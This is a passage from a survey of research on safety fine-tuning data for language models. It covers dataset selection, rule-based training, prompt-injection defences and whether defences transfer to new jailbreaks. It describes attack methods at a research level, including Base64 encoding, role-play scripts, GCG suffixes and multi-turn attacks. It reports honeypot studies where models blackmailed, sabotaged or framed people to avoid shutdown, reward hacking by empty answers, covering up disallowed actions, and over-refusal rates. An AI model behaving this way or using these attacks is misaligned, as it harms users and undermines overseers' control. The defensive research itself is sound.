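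To find the features related to safety, they compare how often each one is active in safety prompts and in general prompts from Alpaca. If these shares are $p_{\text{safe}}$ and $p_{\text{gen}}$, the feature's score is

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{safe}}}{1-p_{\text{safe}}} - \log\frac{p_{\text{gen}}}{1-p_{\text{gen}}}$$

apart from a small constant that avoids division by zero. A feature that is active in 10% of safety prompts and 1% of general ones scores about 2.4. Every feature with a positive score counts as safety-related, so the size of the score matters only for breaking ties.

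The program then builds the dataset one prompt at a time. At each step, it counts the safety-related features each remaining prompt would add, divides by the prompt's number of words, and takes the prompt with the highest result. A 17-word question about getting away with corporate fraud ranked eighth because it activates features for legal loopholes, financial misconduct and human rights abuses. A 212-word prompt that repeats a single request three times ranked 18,773rd. Without dividing by length, the program would favour long prompts, many of them jailbreaks. Models trained on such a selection gave more unsafe responses to plain harmful requests.

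In a test with 1,200 examples, SALAD-Bench's jailbreaks succeeded 10.0% of the time after this selection and 19.7% after random selection. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the coverage of safety features. But when they chose prompts that covered as few features as possible, the model still did better than with random selection on three of six tests, so coverage may not be the whole explanation.

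The finished Less is Safer dataset has 1,200 safety examples and 1,200 harmless look-alikes. To choose these numbers, the team first trained a Llama 3.1 model on 600 to 1,800 safety examples alone. The share of unsafe responses fell from 2.75% with 600 examples to 1.00% with 1,000 and 0.85% with 1,200, then levelled off. The team then combined 1,000, 1,200 or 1,400 safety examples with 600 to 1,400 look-alikes. Each cell below shows the percentage of unsafe responses, then the percentage of harmless prompts refused.

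| Safety examples | 600 look-alikes | 800 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,400 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 1.90 / 3.2 | 1.95 / 2.0 | 1.55 / 2.2 | 1.60 / 1.2 | 1.50 / 1.0 |
| 1,200 | 1.45 / 4.0 | 1.45 / 2.8 | 1.10 / 2.8 | **1.10 / 1.4** | 1.20 / 1.8 |
| 1,400 | 1.15 / 5.0 | 1.10 / 2.4 | 1.10 / 4.2 | 1.10 / 2.0 | 1.05 / 1.6 |

Li and colleagues chose 1,200 of each because the set is fairly small and balanced, and no other mixture beat it on both measures. But the margins are small. With 500 harmless prompts, the difference between 1.4% and 1.0% is two prompts. The validation prompts also came from the same sources as the training data. On five public over-refusal tests, the finished Llama model refused between 10.5% and 51.9% of harmless prompts.

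The team compared Less is Safer with two much larger datasets, starting from the same Llama model each time. TRIDENT-Edge is the version of TRIDENT that includes disguised requests. The last two columns show percentages averaged over several tests.

| Training data | Examples | Harmful requests that failed | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Less is Safer | 2,400 | 95.6 | 72.3 |
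| Selected safety examples only | 2,400 | 97.9 | 43.5 |
| TRIDENT-Edge, random sample | 2,400 | 97.7 | 48.0 |
| TRIDENT-Edge, all | 19,000 | 98.0 | 50.8 |
| WildJailbreak, random sample | 2,400 | 82.3 | 63.2 |
| WildJailbreak, all | 262,000 | 89.3 | 71.5 |

Less is Safer had the best overall balance, on this model and on Qwen3.5 9B. With TRIDENT, 2,400 examples protected the model almost as well as 19,000, which supports the claim that most safety examples are redundant. But a random sample of 2,400 did about as well as the selected one, so these results don't show that careful selection helps. The advantage of Less is Safer seems to come mainly from its harmless look-alikes, which TRIDENT doesn't have. With WildJailbreak, the full dataset was clearly better than the sample.

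Using the small set reduced the loss of general ability by less than its size would suggest. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct lost 1.6 points on MMLU after training on the small set, compared with 2.1 points after training on all of TRIDENT-Edge.

*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. A small classifier estimates the probability of a refusal from the model's internal state at each token. In poorly protected models, this estimate stays high through most of the reasoning and then drops sharply just before the answer. This suggests that the model has detected the harm and needs only a small repair, so the researchers train it on the examples with the largest drop.

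They selected 700 of 40,000 WildJailbreak examples this way. Training on those 700 cut jailbreak success against two small DeepSeek reasoning models from 19% and 38% to 6% for both. Training on all 40,000 cut it to 2% and 1%. The models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell by 1.0 and 0.7 points with the small set and by 2.0 and 2.5 points with the full set. But the main comparison has no random sample of 700, so it doesn't show how much the choice of examples contributed.

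### Safety data that resembles the later task

Another reason to select examples is to make protection last when someone fine-tunes the model later. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2026) reports that safety data gives less durable protection when it resembles the later task. Its explanation is that similar data activate the same internal pathways, so the later training overwrites the weights that safety depends on.

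The researchers trained Llama 2 base models on 52,000 general conversations plus safety examples from a pool of 7,774. They then fine-tuned each model on one of four tasks: Alpaca, conversation summaries, 100 requests for lists, or 100 harmful questions with harmful answers. To measure similarity, they ran each safety and task example through a model without safety training and recorded the model's final internal state at the last token of the response. They used these states to calculate each safety example's average cosine similarity to the task's examples. The 1,000 or 5,000 most similar safety examples went into one training set, the least similar into a second, and a random sample into a third.

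The headline result, and the largest gap in harmful responses, was 10.33 percentage points. It occurred in the 13-billion-parameter model after training on 5,000 safety examples and then on summaries. The model gave harmful responses to 80.33% of the test requests when its safety data resembled the summaries, and to 70.00% when it did not. For the 7-billion-parameter model without additional defences, seven of the eight gaps were 5 points or less, and in one of those seven the similar data protected the model better.

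Applying this finding has a drawback, because a developer who keeps only dissimilar examples discards the rest. Without additional defences, the full pool protected the models better than the 5,000 least similar examples in seven of eight comparisons, even though it included the examples most like the later task. The 13-billion-parameter model's 70.00% would have been 53.33% with the full pool.

The developer also has to know the later task in advance, as *Pharmacist* (Liu, Mu and colleagues, 2025) points out. The paper studied later training on data that included harmful examples, and tested a method that picks the safety examples least similar to that data. Its averages imply that the share of harmful responses was about 12 points higher with this method than with random selection. *Pharmacist*'s own method simulates a step of harmful training and favours the safety examples that best keep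 the model safe afterwards. It beat random selection by 3.5 points on average.

### Whether a thousand examples are enough

Bianchi and colleagues tested their models only on direct requests and expected expert attackers to find jailbreaks. Later studies of small sets included adversarial prompts, and extra data often helped against them. Fewer jailbreaks succeeded after training on Yin and colleagues' full dataset than after training on their 700 examples. In Li and colleagues' experiments on Qwen, jailbreaks from the S-Eval safety benchmark succeeded 8.8% of the time after training on all of TRIDENT-Edge and 13.4% after training on 2,400 of its examples chosen at random. The figure was 26.2% after training on the Less is Safer data, perhaps because only half of those examples are safety data. These tests used fixed prompts, so they don't show how well small sets protect against an attacker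 who adapts to the model.

Small sets worked even on models with no earlier safety training, including those in Bianchi and colleagues' experiments and in Li and colleagues' main comparison. Pham and colleagues write about preserving safety, but their main model also appears to have had no safety training. The starting model still makes a large difference. On Pham and colleagues' harm scale from 0 to 4, Llama 3 scored 1.80 after training with 100 random safety examples, while the safety-trained Llama 3 Instruct scored 0.83.

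The clearest evidence against relying on a thousand examples comes from Hsiung and colleagues. Before any later fine-tuning, their 7-billion-parameter model gave harmful responses to 63% of test requests with no safety data, about 21% with 1,000 examples, 7% with 5,000 and 3% with the full pool. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, more data also made protection more durable. With one training method, the rate of harmful responses after harmful fine-tuning was 64.3% with 1,000 safety examples and 51.3% with 5,000.

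Li and colleagues used 1,000 safety examples to reduce their Llama model's unsafe responses to 1% on their validation prompts. Those prompts closely resembled the training data, which partly explains the contrast with Hsiung and colleagues' results. Li and colleagues also trained on safety examples alone in a separate final stage, while Hsiung and colleagues mixed their 1,000 safety examples with 52,000 general conversations, so safety data made up less than 2% of the total.

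## The case for teaching reasons and rules instead of cases

When the training data contain refusals without explanations, the model has to infer what the refusals have in common. It may learn the rule the developer intended, or it may only learn to refuse prompts that contain certain words or follow the form of a known jailbreak. Both can fit the training data equally well, and the difference appears only on requests the data don't cover. Some researchers therefore want each target response to include the rule that applies or the reasons for the decision, hoping that the model will reason the same way about unfamiliar requests.

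The approach goes back to OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), which describes the safety training of o1 and the company's other early reasoning models. OpenAI argues that a model trained on labelled examples has to infer the standard behind them, which takes a lot of data and often puts the line between harmful and harmless in the wrong place. Earlier methods also used written rules, but only to decide how to label responses, and did not train the model on the rules themselves.

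### Putting the rule in and taking it out again

The recipe has four steps:

1. The developer sorts prompts by the kind of harm they involve and writes a policy for each kind.
2. A reasoning model receives a prompt together with the relevant policy. It writes out its reasoning, which refers to the policy, and then its response.
3. A judge model that can also see the policy scores the result, and the developer discards the poor ones.
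4. The developer deletes the policy from the prompt and trains the model by SFT on the remaining examples.

If $x$ is the request, $\pi$ the policy, $c$ the reasoning and $y$ the response, then

$$(c, y) \sim p_{\text{gen}}(\,\cdot \mid \pi, x), \qquad L = -\log p_\theta(c, y \mid x)$$

Only the first expression includes the policy, so the model has to reproduce reasoning that depends on a text it can't see. This pushes it to store the text's content in its weights. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning, with the same judge scoring the responses. Nobody had to write target responses by hand.

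In one published example, a user writes in a simple letter-substitution cipher to ask for a way to take payments that the police can't trace. o1 decodes the text in its reasoning, recognises the trick, goes through the policy on illegal behaviour and refuses.

On StrongREJECT's jailbreaks and XSTest's harmless prompts, o1 achieved a better combination of safety and helpfulness than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. But o1 was the only reasoning model of the four, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of learning the policies from that of reasoning before answering.

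The recipe is less dependable when one model (the teacher) writes the reasoning and another (the student) learns from it. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, tried many pairings of seven teachers and six students. The safest teachers didn't always produce the safest students, and weak teachers made students less useful. A 14-billion-parameter student lost about half its general ability after training on the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher.

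The students also kept some unsafe behaviour from before the training. Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight responses to each harmful request, and for many requests that had drawn an unsafe answer, more than half of the eight were safe. Even the unsafe responses tended to contain reasoning, so a model can learn to deliberate without reliably reaching the right decision. In the unsafe cases, the student's internal state was closer to the original model's. Picking the response whose state was least similar to the original model's cut attack success by 28 to 35% on three tests, but lowered scores by 8% on mathematics and 11% on general knowledge.

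### Rules for secure code

Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025), in *PurpCode*, applied the method to programming. They are the University of Illinois team that won the defenders' prize in Amazon's contest. Programming suits the approach because the rules already exist. MITRE, for example, catalogues 943 kinds of software weakness. That is too many for one prompt, so the team gave the model that wrote the examples three kinds of rules:

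- a procedure for working out what the user wants and then either refusing or helping with the safe part;
- a safety policy, which explicitly allows explanations of security concepts so that the model doesn't refuse them;
- hints about the particular flaws that this request might lead to, with good and bad code for each.

For example, if a user asks for code to load a YAML file, the reasoning should mention the risk of unchecked input, and the code should use the library's safe loading function.

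The rules determined the answers, but the team still needed red-team data for the prompts. It collected 91,974 pieces of code from a database of real vulnerabilities, public datasets, and DeepSeek-R1, which it asked to write code that breaks rules real programs rarely break. Analysers confirmed a flaw in only 7,288 of these pieces, which DeepSeek-R1 turned into 69,000 prompts. Some are requests for a program that would probably have the flaw, some contain harmless code that would naturally continue into something risky, and others are requests to change code that is already vulnerable. The team added 24,000 requests for help with cyberattacks and made jailbreak versions of some prompts, 27,000 single-turn and 6,500 multi-turn.

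Training had two stages. In the first, rule learning, the model wrote eight responses to each prompt with the rules in view, and one that passed the checks became an SFT target. This stage used about 32,000 examples: 12,000 on secure code, 8,000 on malicious requests, 8,000 on ordinary coding tasks and 4,000 on harmless security questions. The second stage was reinforcement learning on about 143,000 prompts. If the security questions count as utility data, safety data made up about 60% of each stage's data.

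In the second stage, a response earned 1 if it passed every check and otherwise usually 0. Liu and colleagues found that models could exploit this by writing no code at all, since an empty answer has no flaws. They therefore gave refusals on secure-coding tasks a reward of 0.8. Training depends on how each reward $r_i$ compares with the rewards of the other responses to the same prompt:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

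Here $\bar{r}$ is the average reward for that prompt and $s$ is the standard deviation.

Suppose the model writes secure code three times and refuses once. The mean reward is 0.95, so training makes the refusal less likely. If the other three responses contain flaws instead, the mean is 0.2 and training makes the refusal more likely. When all the rewards are equal, the prompt provides no training signal.

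The table shows results, in percent, for a 14-billion-parameter version. SafeCoder is an earlier method that learns by contrasting secure and insecure programs, without written rules.

| Test | Original model | After rule learning | After reinforcement learning | SafeCoder |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Secure code, CodeLMSec | 39.6 | 54.7 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Secure code, attacks from the contest | 47.9 | 59.1 | 79.3 | 67.9 |
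| Code both secure and correct, CWEval | 48.0 | 52.0 | 52.0 | 20.0 |
| Harmless requests answered, XSTest | 86.8 | 93.4 | 96.8 | 23.2 |
| Working code, HumanEval+ | 79.9 | 81.1 | 82.4 | 48.8 |

SafeCoder, which doesn't teach rules, almost matched PurpCode on CodeLMSec but refused most harmless requests. The lack of rules may not explain those refusals, because ProSec doesn't teach rules either, yet it answered 87.2% of the XSTest requests and had the best CWEval score, 56.0%. Most of PurpCode's improvement in security also came from reinforcement learning, which rewards any answer that passes the checks. Learning the rules mainly prepared the model for that stage. Liu and colleagues report that skipping rule learning was ineffective in a preliminary experiment, because the original model couldn't produce good enough reasoning to reinforce.

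The weakest result is on CWEval, where the score rose by only four points. CWEval is the only security test in the table that also requires the program to work.

The evidence that the training carried over to new situations is stronger. The team had focused on Python, but the 32-billion-parameter model also wrote more secure code in C++, Java, PHP and Rust. In 1,000 conversations that attackers had designed for the team's own contest model, it produced secure code 77.6% of the time, compared with 57.3% for Claude Sonnet 4, the next best of the models tested in 2025. A multi-turn jailbreak succeeded more often against PurpCode (12.2% of the time) than against Claude (4.9%). Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because their reinforcement learning used only single-turn prompts.

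### Reasoning about each instruction in a prompt

Injection datasets such as SecAlign teach a model to ignore instructions that appear in the data. This works less well when an attacker's instruction blends into the surrounding text. In *Know Thy Enemy*, Chang, Li and colleagues (2026) instead train the model to examine every instruction. Their method, InstruCoT, adds three reasoning steps to each example. The model lists all the instructions in the prompt without judging them, explains whether each one conflicts with the system message, and then decides which to follow. They add the same steps to harmless prompts so that the model doesn't learn to treat every instruction as an attack.

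GPT-4.1 wrote both the injections and the reasoning. Some injections are requests for private information or harmful content. Others are meant to draw the model away from its assigned job, and these vary in how far they stray from its field and topic. For a cooking assistant, a request for a different recipe would be a much subtler attack than a request for tax advice. The program places injections in the user's message, in outside data, in both, or in an otherwise empty prompt.

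Reviewers compared the resulting dataset with those behind StruQ, SecAlign, Meta-SecAlign and ISE, which trains models to rank instructions by their source. They assessed the range of positions and applications, the complexity of the injections and whether each example was valid. SecAlign's random tasks, for example, appear only in the data and seldom resemble the original task.

Across four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, InstruCoT resisted an average of 92.5% of attempts to change the model's behaviour, 98.0% of attempts to obtain private information and 90.9% of attempts to get harmful output. It beat the other defences by 25.8 to 82.5% on the first measure and by smaller margins on the other two. InstruCoT used both reasoning and more varied injections, and the variety alone could account for much of the lead.

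### Explaining good behaviour to Claude

Anthropic has published a cleaner comparison of cases and reasons. In 2025 the company reported that models placed in fictional dilemmas sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to train this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4. They tested the model with honeypots, which give it a goal and an unethical way to achieve it, and averaged the results of three: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

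| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour on the honeypots |
|---|---:|---:|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which it also explains its values | 30 million | about 3% |
| More of these explained dilemmas | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The AI turned down the unethical option in every example in the second row, yet this data barely helped. The researchers generated the better answers in the third row by adding instructions, such as to be honest and to work within established rules, which they deleted before training. The results were similar when they cut the datasets to 8,000 conversations each, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference. The training data contained no hidden reasoning, so the explanations were in the visible answers.

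The advice dataset is the most surprising because it looks so unlike the test. The honeypots require the AI to act, often using tools, while in the advice data it only advises a user who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. Claude wrote the scenarios from sections of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. It revised each prompt, drafted an answer, and then rewrote the answer while referring to the relevant section.

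Without that final rewrite, misbehaviour was 19%, little better than with no extra training. Leaving out the revision of the prompts raised it only to 2%. Training on conversations about ethics was therefore not enough by itself, and nearly all of the benefit depended on the quality of the answers.

Training on the test-like dilemmas also improved only the honeypot results, not those of a separate automated audit that covers a wider range of misbehaviour. A developer who trains this way loses a useful warning sign without fixing the underlying problem. The model trained on advice had the best overall misbehaviour score on the audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on test-like dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. These two models differ in many other ways, so the experimental models are better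 evidence.

Kutasov and colleagues think the original failures came from a gap in the training data. Claude 4's safety training was almost entirely chat, so in a dramatic scenario with tools, the model relied on what it had learned about AIs in pretraining, much of it from science fiction. In one test, Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

They tried to change those expectations directly, by training the base model on documents before it learned to chat. Some of the documents discussed Claude's constitution, and others were stories about AIs that behave well and their reasons for doing so. Training on a large set of both reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmless behaviour. The model also learned the facts of the constitution better from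 documents than from the same material in question-and-answer form, perhaps because models acquire most of their knowledge from documents.

These results measure how a model acts under pressure, not whether it resists jailbreaks, so the numbers don't apply to refusal data. The most relevant finding for a safety dataset is that two sets of examples with the same correct decisions had very different effects.

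### When the lesson doesn't carry over

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), also at Anthropic, was less hopeful. *Interpretability team priorities update* says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Anthropic had by then been using the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* in its production models since Opus 4.5, so inexperience with them doesn't explain this assessment. Lindsey also mentions that Claude and other systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. The models might have behaved worse without being taught reasons, but these incidents show that serious failures remain even with that training.

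*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a few contrary examples might stop a model from acting on rules it learned from documents. The researchers invented a dispatcher's job, choosing ships for trading runs, and trained models on documents about a charter that dispatchers should follow even at a cost. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 choices for which the charter and the pursuit of profit gave the same answer. When the two later conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time. After the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that put profit first, it followed the charter only 13% of the time, though it still endorsed the charter in conversation.

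The 2% figure makes the documents look weaker than they were, because those 164 examples were the only ones that distinguished the two motives. But safety data may have the same weakness, because most refusals are compatible with several rules. A few badly labelled examples near the boundary could strongly influence which rule the model learns.

Rules that the model had only read about were also harder to teach. Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of five of the charter's seven clauses and tested them on the other two. Training on the charter documents raised compliance with those two from 19% to 53% in the largest model, and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter one. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' demonstrations of the two clauses with general descriptions. Models learned the five clauses covered by the fine-tuning examples fully even without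 the documents.

Reinforcement learning could weaken the effect too. In another model, the charter documents made a difference of 34 points after SFT but only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model reasoned in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter and then chose profit anyway. Anthropic found that the benefits lasted, but its rewards favoured the same behaviour as its documents, whereas the rewards here were compatible with either motive.

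Examples may therefore be needed to show what a rule means in practice. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) reports that simple rules combined with worked cases generalise better than long, detailed rules alone, and lead to less over-refusal. Kutasov and colleagues found that teaching principles and demonstrating good behaviour together seemed to work best.

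## Whether training on known attacks protects against new ones

Patching failures, generating known attacks, selecting a few good examples and teaching rules all aim to make a model behave well on prompts that aren't in its training data. Their supporters disagree about how far the training generalises. Those who favour patching expect new attacks to keep getting through, while those who favour rules hope the training will transfer to attacks disguised in new ways.

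### Four tests of transfer

Researchers often report that a defence "generalises", but they mean very different things by it. From easiest to hardest, they test:

| Test | What the model faces | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New request | A known attack around a harmful request that the training data don't contain | A familiar role-play script about a different crime |
| New variant | A different version of a known attack | A nonsense suffix from the same search that produced the training suffixes |
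| Unseen kind | An attack that works in a way the training data don't cover | Encoded text, when the data contain only role-play |
| Adaptive attacker | Someone who tries attacks on the trained model and changes them until one works | A program that rewrites its prompt after each refusal |

Under a lenient standard, a model passes if training at least halves the attack's success rate. A model that passes can still be easy to attack, since an attack that worked 90% of the time before training could still work 45% of the time afterward.

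An attack can be both unseen and adaptive, and attackers adapt to different degrees. ARES's second round ran the same attacking program against the repaired model, which is a harder test than replaying old prompts but an easier one than facing an unfamiliar attacker. The Nova organisers observed that defenders resisted new variants of attacks from earlier tournaments. The distinction between similar and unfamiliar cases also matters outside jailbreaks. In *Teaching Claude Why*, training on dilemmas like those in a test improved results on that test but not on a broader audit.

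### Why transfer can fail

Wei and colleagues gave the standard explanation in 2023, identifying two weaknesses of safety training. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse, and an attacker can set these objectives against each other, for instance by telling the model not to use common refusal phrases. The second is mismatched generalisation, where the model can handle a kind of input that its safety training never covered.

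Their clearest example of a mismatch is Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. GPT-4 had learned it in pretraining, but its safety data probably contained no encoded requests. The model complied with 34% of 32 harmful requests in this form, compared with 3% of plain ones. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with only 3% of the encoded requests, mostly because it couldn't decode them. Making a model more capable can therefore make new attacks possible unless the safety data also cover its new abilities.

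Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play. Every role-play attack they tried on it failed, including one that worked on GPT-4 75% of the time. But for each of their 32 requests, at least one of their 28 attacks succeeded. Claude's resistance to role-play attacks held for new requests but did not extend to unseen kinds of attack. Claude also failed against an attacker who could only pick from a list, which is a weak form of adaptation. It refused a harmless control prompt inside the role-play scripts too, so it may have learned to recognise the scripts rather than the harm.

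These models are long out of date, and any developer can now add Base64 to the training data. Base64 then becomes a known attack, but the data still doesn't cover the next encoding attackers try.

A year later, Jain, Lubana and colleagues looked for the cause inside the model in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024). They built an artificial task in which each input combines an operation with something to apply it to. Neither part is unsafe alone, but some combinations are, just as it is fine to design a bicycle or describe the history of bombs but not to design a bomb. They trained small models on this task, then fine-tuned them to give a fixed null output for unsafe combinations.

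Let $a$ be the model's internal state for an input, and let $\mu_S$ and $\mu_U$ be the average states for safe and unsafe inputs. Their measure is

$$\tau = \lVert a - \mu_U \rVert - \lVert a - \mu_S \rVert$$

which is positive when the input lies closer to the safe average. Safety fine-tuning pushed safe and unsafe inputs into separate clusters, and the change in the weights acted mainly on the unsafe ones. To imitate mismatched generalisation, the researchers gave some operations a second name that never appeared in the safety data. Unsafe inputs with the new name, like the other successful attacks, produced internal states close to those of safe inputs. The change in the weights barely affected them, so nothing triggered the refusal.

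Depending on the kind of jailbreak, between 31.5% and 97.2% of attempts succeeded against a model trained with DPO, so these models mostly fail on kinds they weren't trained on. The explanation that successful attacks resemble safe inputs is plausible but incomplete. Jain and colleagues analysed only successful attacks, which we would expect to resemble safe inputs to some degree. They found the same clusters in Llama 2 and Llama 3, but their main jailbreak results come from an artificial task. The reasoning models that Yin and colleagues studied in 2025 seem to have failed differently, by detecting the harm and then answering anyway.

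*AttentionSwitch* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for unseen kinds of attack. Its defence selects and rescales some of a model's attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. After training on plain harmful requests alone, the model rejected 96.44% of attacks on average. Adding human-written jailbreaks and optimised suffixes to the training data raised the average only to 96.58%, and over-refusal was about 10% either way. By contrast, when Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on direct requests alone, disguised ones still succeeded 57.5% of the time. The two studies used different models and attacks, but what the training changes inside the model may matter as much as which attacks are in the data.

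### The Purple Problem

Safety training might fail because "harmful" is hard to define, or because training can't enforce even a clear definition. To separate these two causes, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) used an unambiguous definition in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*. A response is unsafe if and only if it contains the word "purple".

ChatGPT wrote 3,552 questions likely to elicit the word "purple", such as what colour red and blue make. The researchers used 2,841 of them to train three 7-billion-parameter models with DPO, on pairs of answers, one with the word and one without. They then attacked the models with GCG, which uses a model's gradients to search for a prompt suffix that produces a chosen response.

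Next they trained on attacks, which is called adversarial training. They collected ten GCG suffixes, added one at random to half of the training questions, and continued the DPO. They tested the retrained model first with ten new suffixes found by attacking the earlier model, then by running the search again on the retrained model. The table shows how often the three models avoided the word, as a range of percentages.

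| Training | Ordinary questions | Suffixes found on the earlier model | Suffixes found on this model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 10.9–15.1 | – | – |
| Plain questions | 100 | – | 0–3.5 |
| Plain questions and ten suffixes | 99.3–100 | 100 | 0–8.7 |

The final models scored perfectly on the tests with new requests and new variants, but failed almost completely against an adaptive attacker. A developer who stopped testing after the ten new suffixes would have reported that the defence worked perfectly.

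Adversarial training made attacks require more computation. Against one model, GCG needed a 20-token suffix and 100 search steps before the training, and 300 tokens and 2,300 steps after it. The attacker also had the model's weights, which users of a hosted model don't have. The new search failed against Llama 2 Chat until the researchers removed the prompt template used in its training.

Training on ten suffixes collected once is also a weak form of adversarial training. Kim and colleagues found that training on more plain questions wouldn't have fixed the vulnerability, but they didn't try attacking and retraining over many rounds. A simple filter that searches the output for the word can enforce this rule, but no such filter exists for malware or fraud.

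### Training internal states instead of responses

If disguised requests get through because the model internally represents them as safe, a developer could train the model's internal state directly. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) compares this approach with ordinary training on responses. Both methods used the same pairs of prompts, each consisting of a plain harmful request $P$ and a disguised version $P'$.

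In the response-based method, the original model answers $P$, and the model in training learns to give the same reasoning and answer to $P'$. Activation consistency training uses no responses. It minimises

$$L = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{t} \big\lVert h_\theta(P')[\ell,t] - h_0(P)[\ell,t] \big\rVert^2$$

where $h_0$ is the original model's internal state and $h_\theta$ is that of the model in training, at layer $\ell$ and token $t$. The sum covers only the tokens that both prompts share at the end, typically about six, which mark where the user's message stops and the assistant's turn begins. Just before it starts to reason, the model should be in the same state as if the request had come without a disguise. This extends refusals that the model already gives, so it can't help with plain requests that the original model would answer.

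The jailbreak data contained only about 100 pairs per model, made mostly with PAIR, and 100 harmless prompts from Alpaca. For the adaptive test, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each defended model, then gave it 40 attempts at each request, counting a request as broken if any attempt succeeded. Each cell below shows the result before training, after response-based training and after activation consistency training, in percent.

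| Model | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacker | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.2 / 0.0 / 4.5 | 94 / 1 / 1 | 83.1 / 80.7 / 75.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6 / 18.4 / 0.0 | 100 / 30 / 0 | 80.3 / 79.3 / 75.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.2 / 51.0 / 2.4 | 100 / 36 / 14 | 60.9 / 58.8 / 57.4 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 73.5 / 14.3 / 11.2 | 88 / 57 / 33 | 69.6 / 69.2 / 66.9 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30.0 / 0.0 / 1.0 | 97 / 15 / 0 | 75.9 / 73.5 / 70.1 |

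On all five models, activation consistency training passed both the new-request test, which used fixed attacks on held-out requests, and the adaptive test. Response-based training failed the new-request test on Qwen3-1.7B and the adaptive test on Gemma. Activation consistency training lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 2.7 to 7.9 points, and response-based training lowered them by 0.4 to 2.4. MMLU doesn't measure whether the trained models refuse harmless requests that are worded like jailbreaks.

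These results don't settle whether the training protects against unseen kinds of attack, because the adaptive attacker started from PAIR-style examples, the same style as the training pairs. The attacker also wasn't always strong. Against Qwen3-1.7B with response-based training, it succeeded less often than the fixed prompts did.

One experiment used an unfamiliar manipulation, replacing each defended model's reasoning with reasoning in which the undefended model had decided to comply. The models with activation consistency training still refused at least 98% of the time, while most of those with response-based training complied. After activation consistency training, refusal apparently no longer depended on what the model wrote while reasoning.

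Prompt injection was much harder to defend against. Shah and colleagues trained on 500 injections built with SecAlign's recipe and 500 harmless prompts. Activation consistency training held attack success on Gemma to between 0% and 3.5% on three sets of fixed injections, including one with positions and wording absent from the training data. But an adaptive attacker with eight tries per example succeeded against Gemma 96.3% of the time. It succeeded 37.0% to 63.0% of the time against the other four models, and only GPT-OSS-20B met the halving standard. Response-based training met that standard only on Phi-4-reasoning, where it also ruined the model's performance on ordinary classification tasks.

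The methods and models were the same in both settings, so passing the adaptive test for jailbreaks is weak evidence of resistance to injections. The results may have differed because the jailbreak attacker had to obtain a whole harmful answer, while the injection attacker only had to make the response begin with "Hacked!".

### Whether regenerated attacks transfer better

The obvious response to the Purple Problem is to keep producing new attacks while the model trains. *MTSA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) did this for multi-turn conversations. The researchers first taught an attacking model four strategies, such as splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts, and had it reason about the conversation before each message. Then, in each of three rounds, the attacker held conversations of up to five turns with the target model, and the researchers updated both models. Each round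 used 600 harmful goals and 1,000 harmless prompts.

The target was rewarded for how the whole conversation ended. An early answer may be harmless by itself and still make a harmful one more likely two turns later, and training on the last turn alone would miss this effect.

The table shows attack success against one target, Zephyr-7B, in percent. Training didn't use ActorAttack or RedQueen, which are multi-turn attacks from other teams.

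| Attack | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Its own final attacker | 74.5 | 42.5 | 30.5 | 23.5 |
| ActorAttack | 43.5 | 24.5 | 17.0 | 12.5 |
| RedQueen | 57.5 | 31.0 | 24.5 | 19.5 |

MTSA passes the new-request and new-variant tests, but it is debatable whether it passes on unseen kinds of attack. The team drew its four strategies from existing multi-turn attacks and cites both of these methods as examples, so the methods may be closer to new variants. The first round produced well over half of the improvement, and the team did not compare MTSA with a model trained on more conversations from the first attacker. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluations are static, which leaves the adaptive test open. Conversation scores barely changed. The paper's reports on over-refusal conflict, since wrongful refusals fall in the main results but rise by 5.62%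 in the text.

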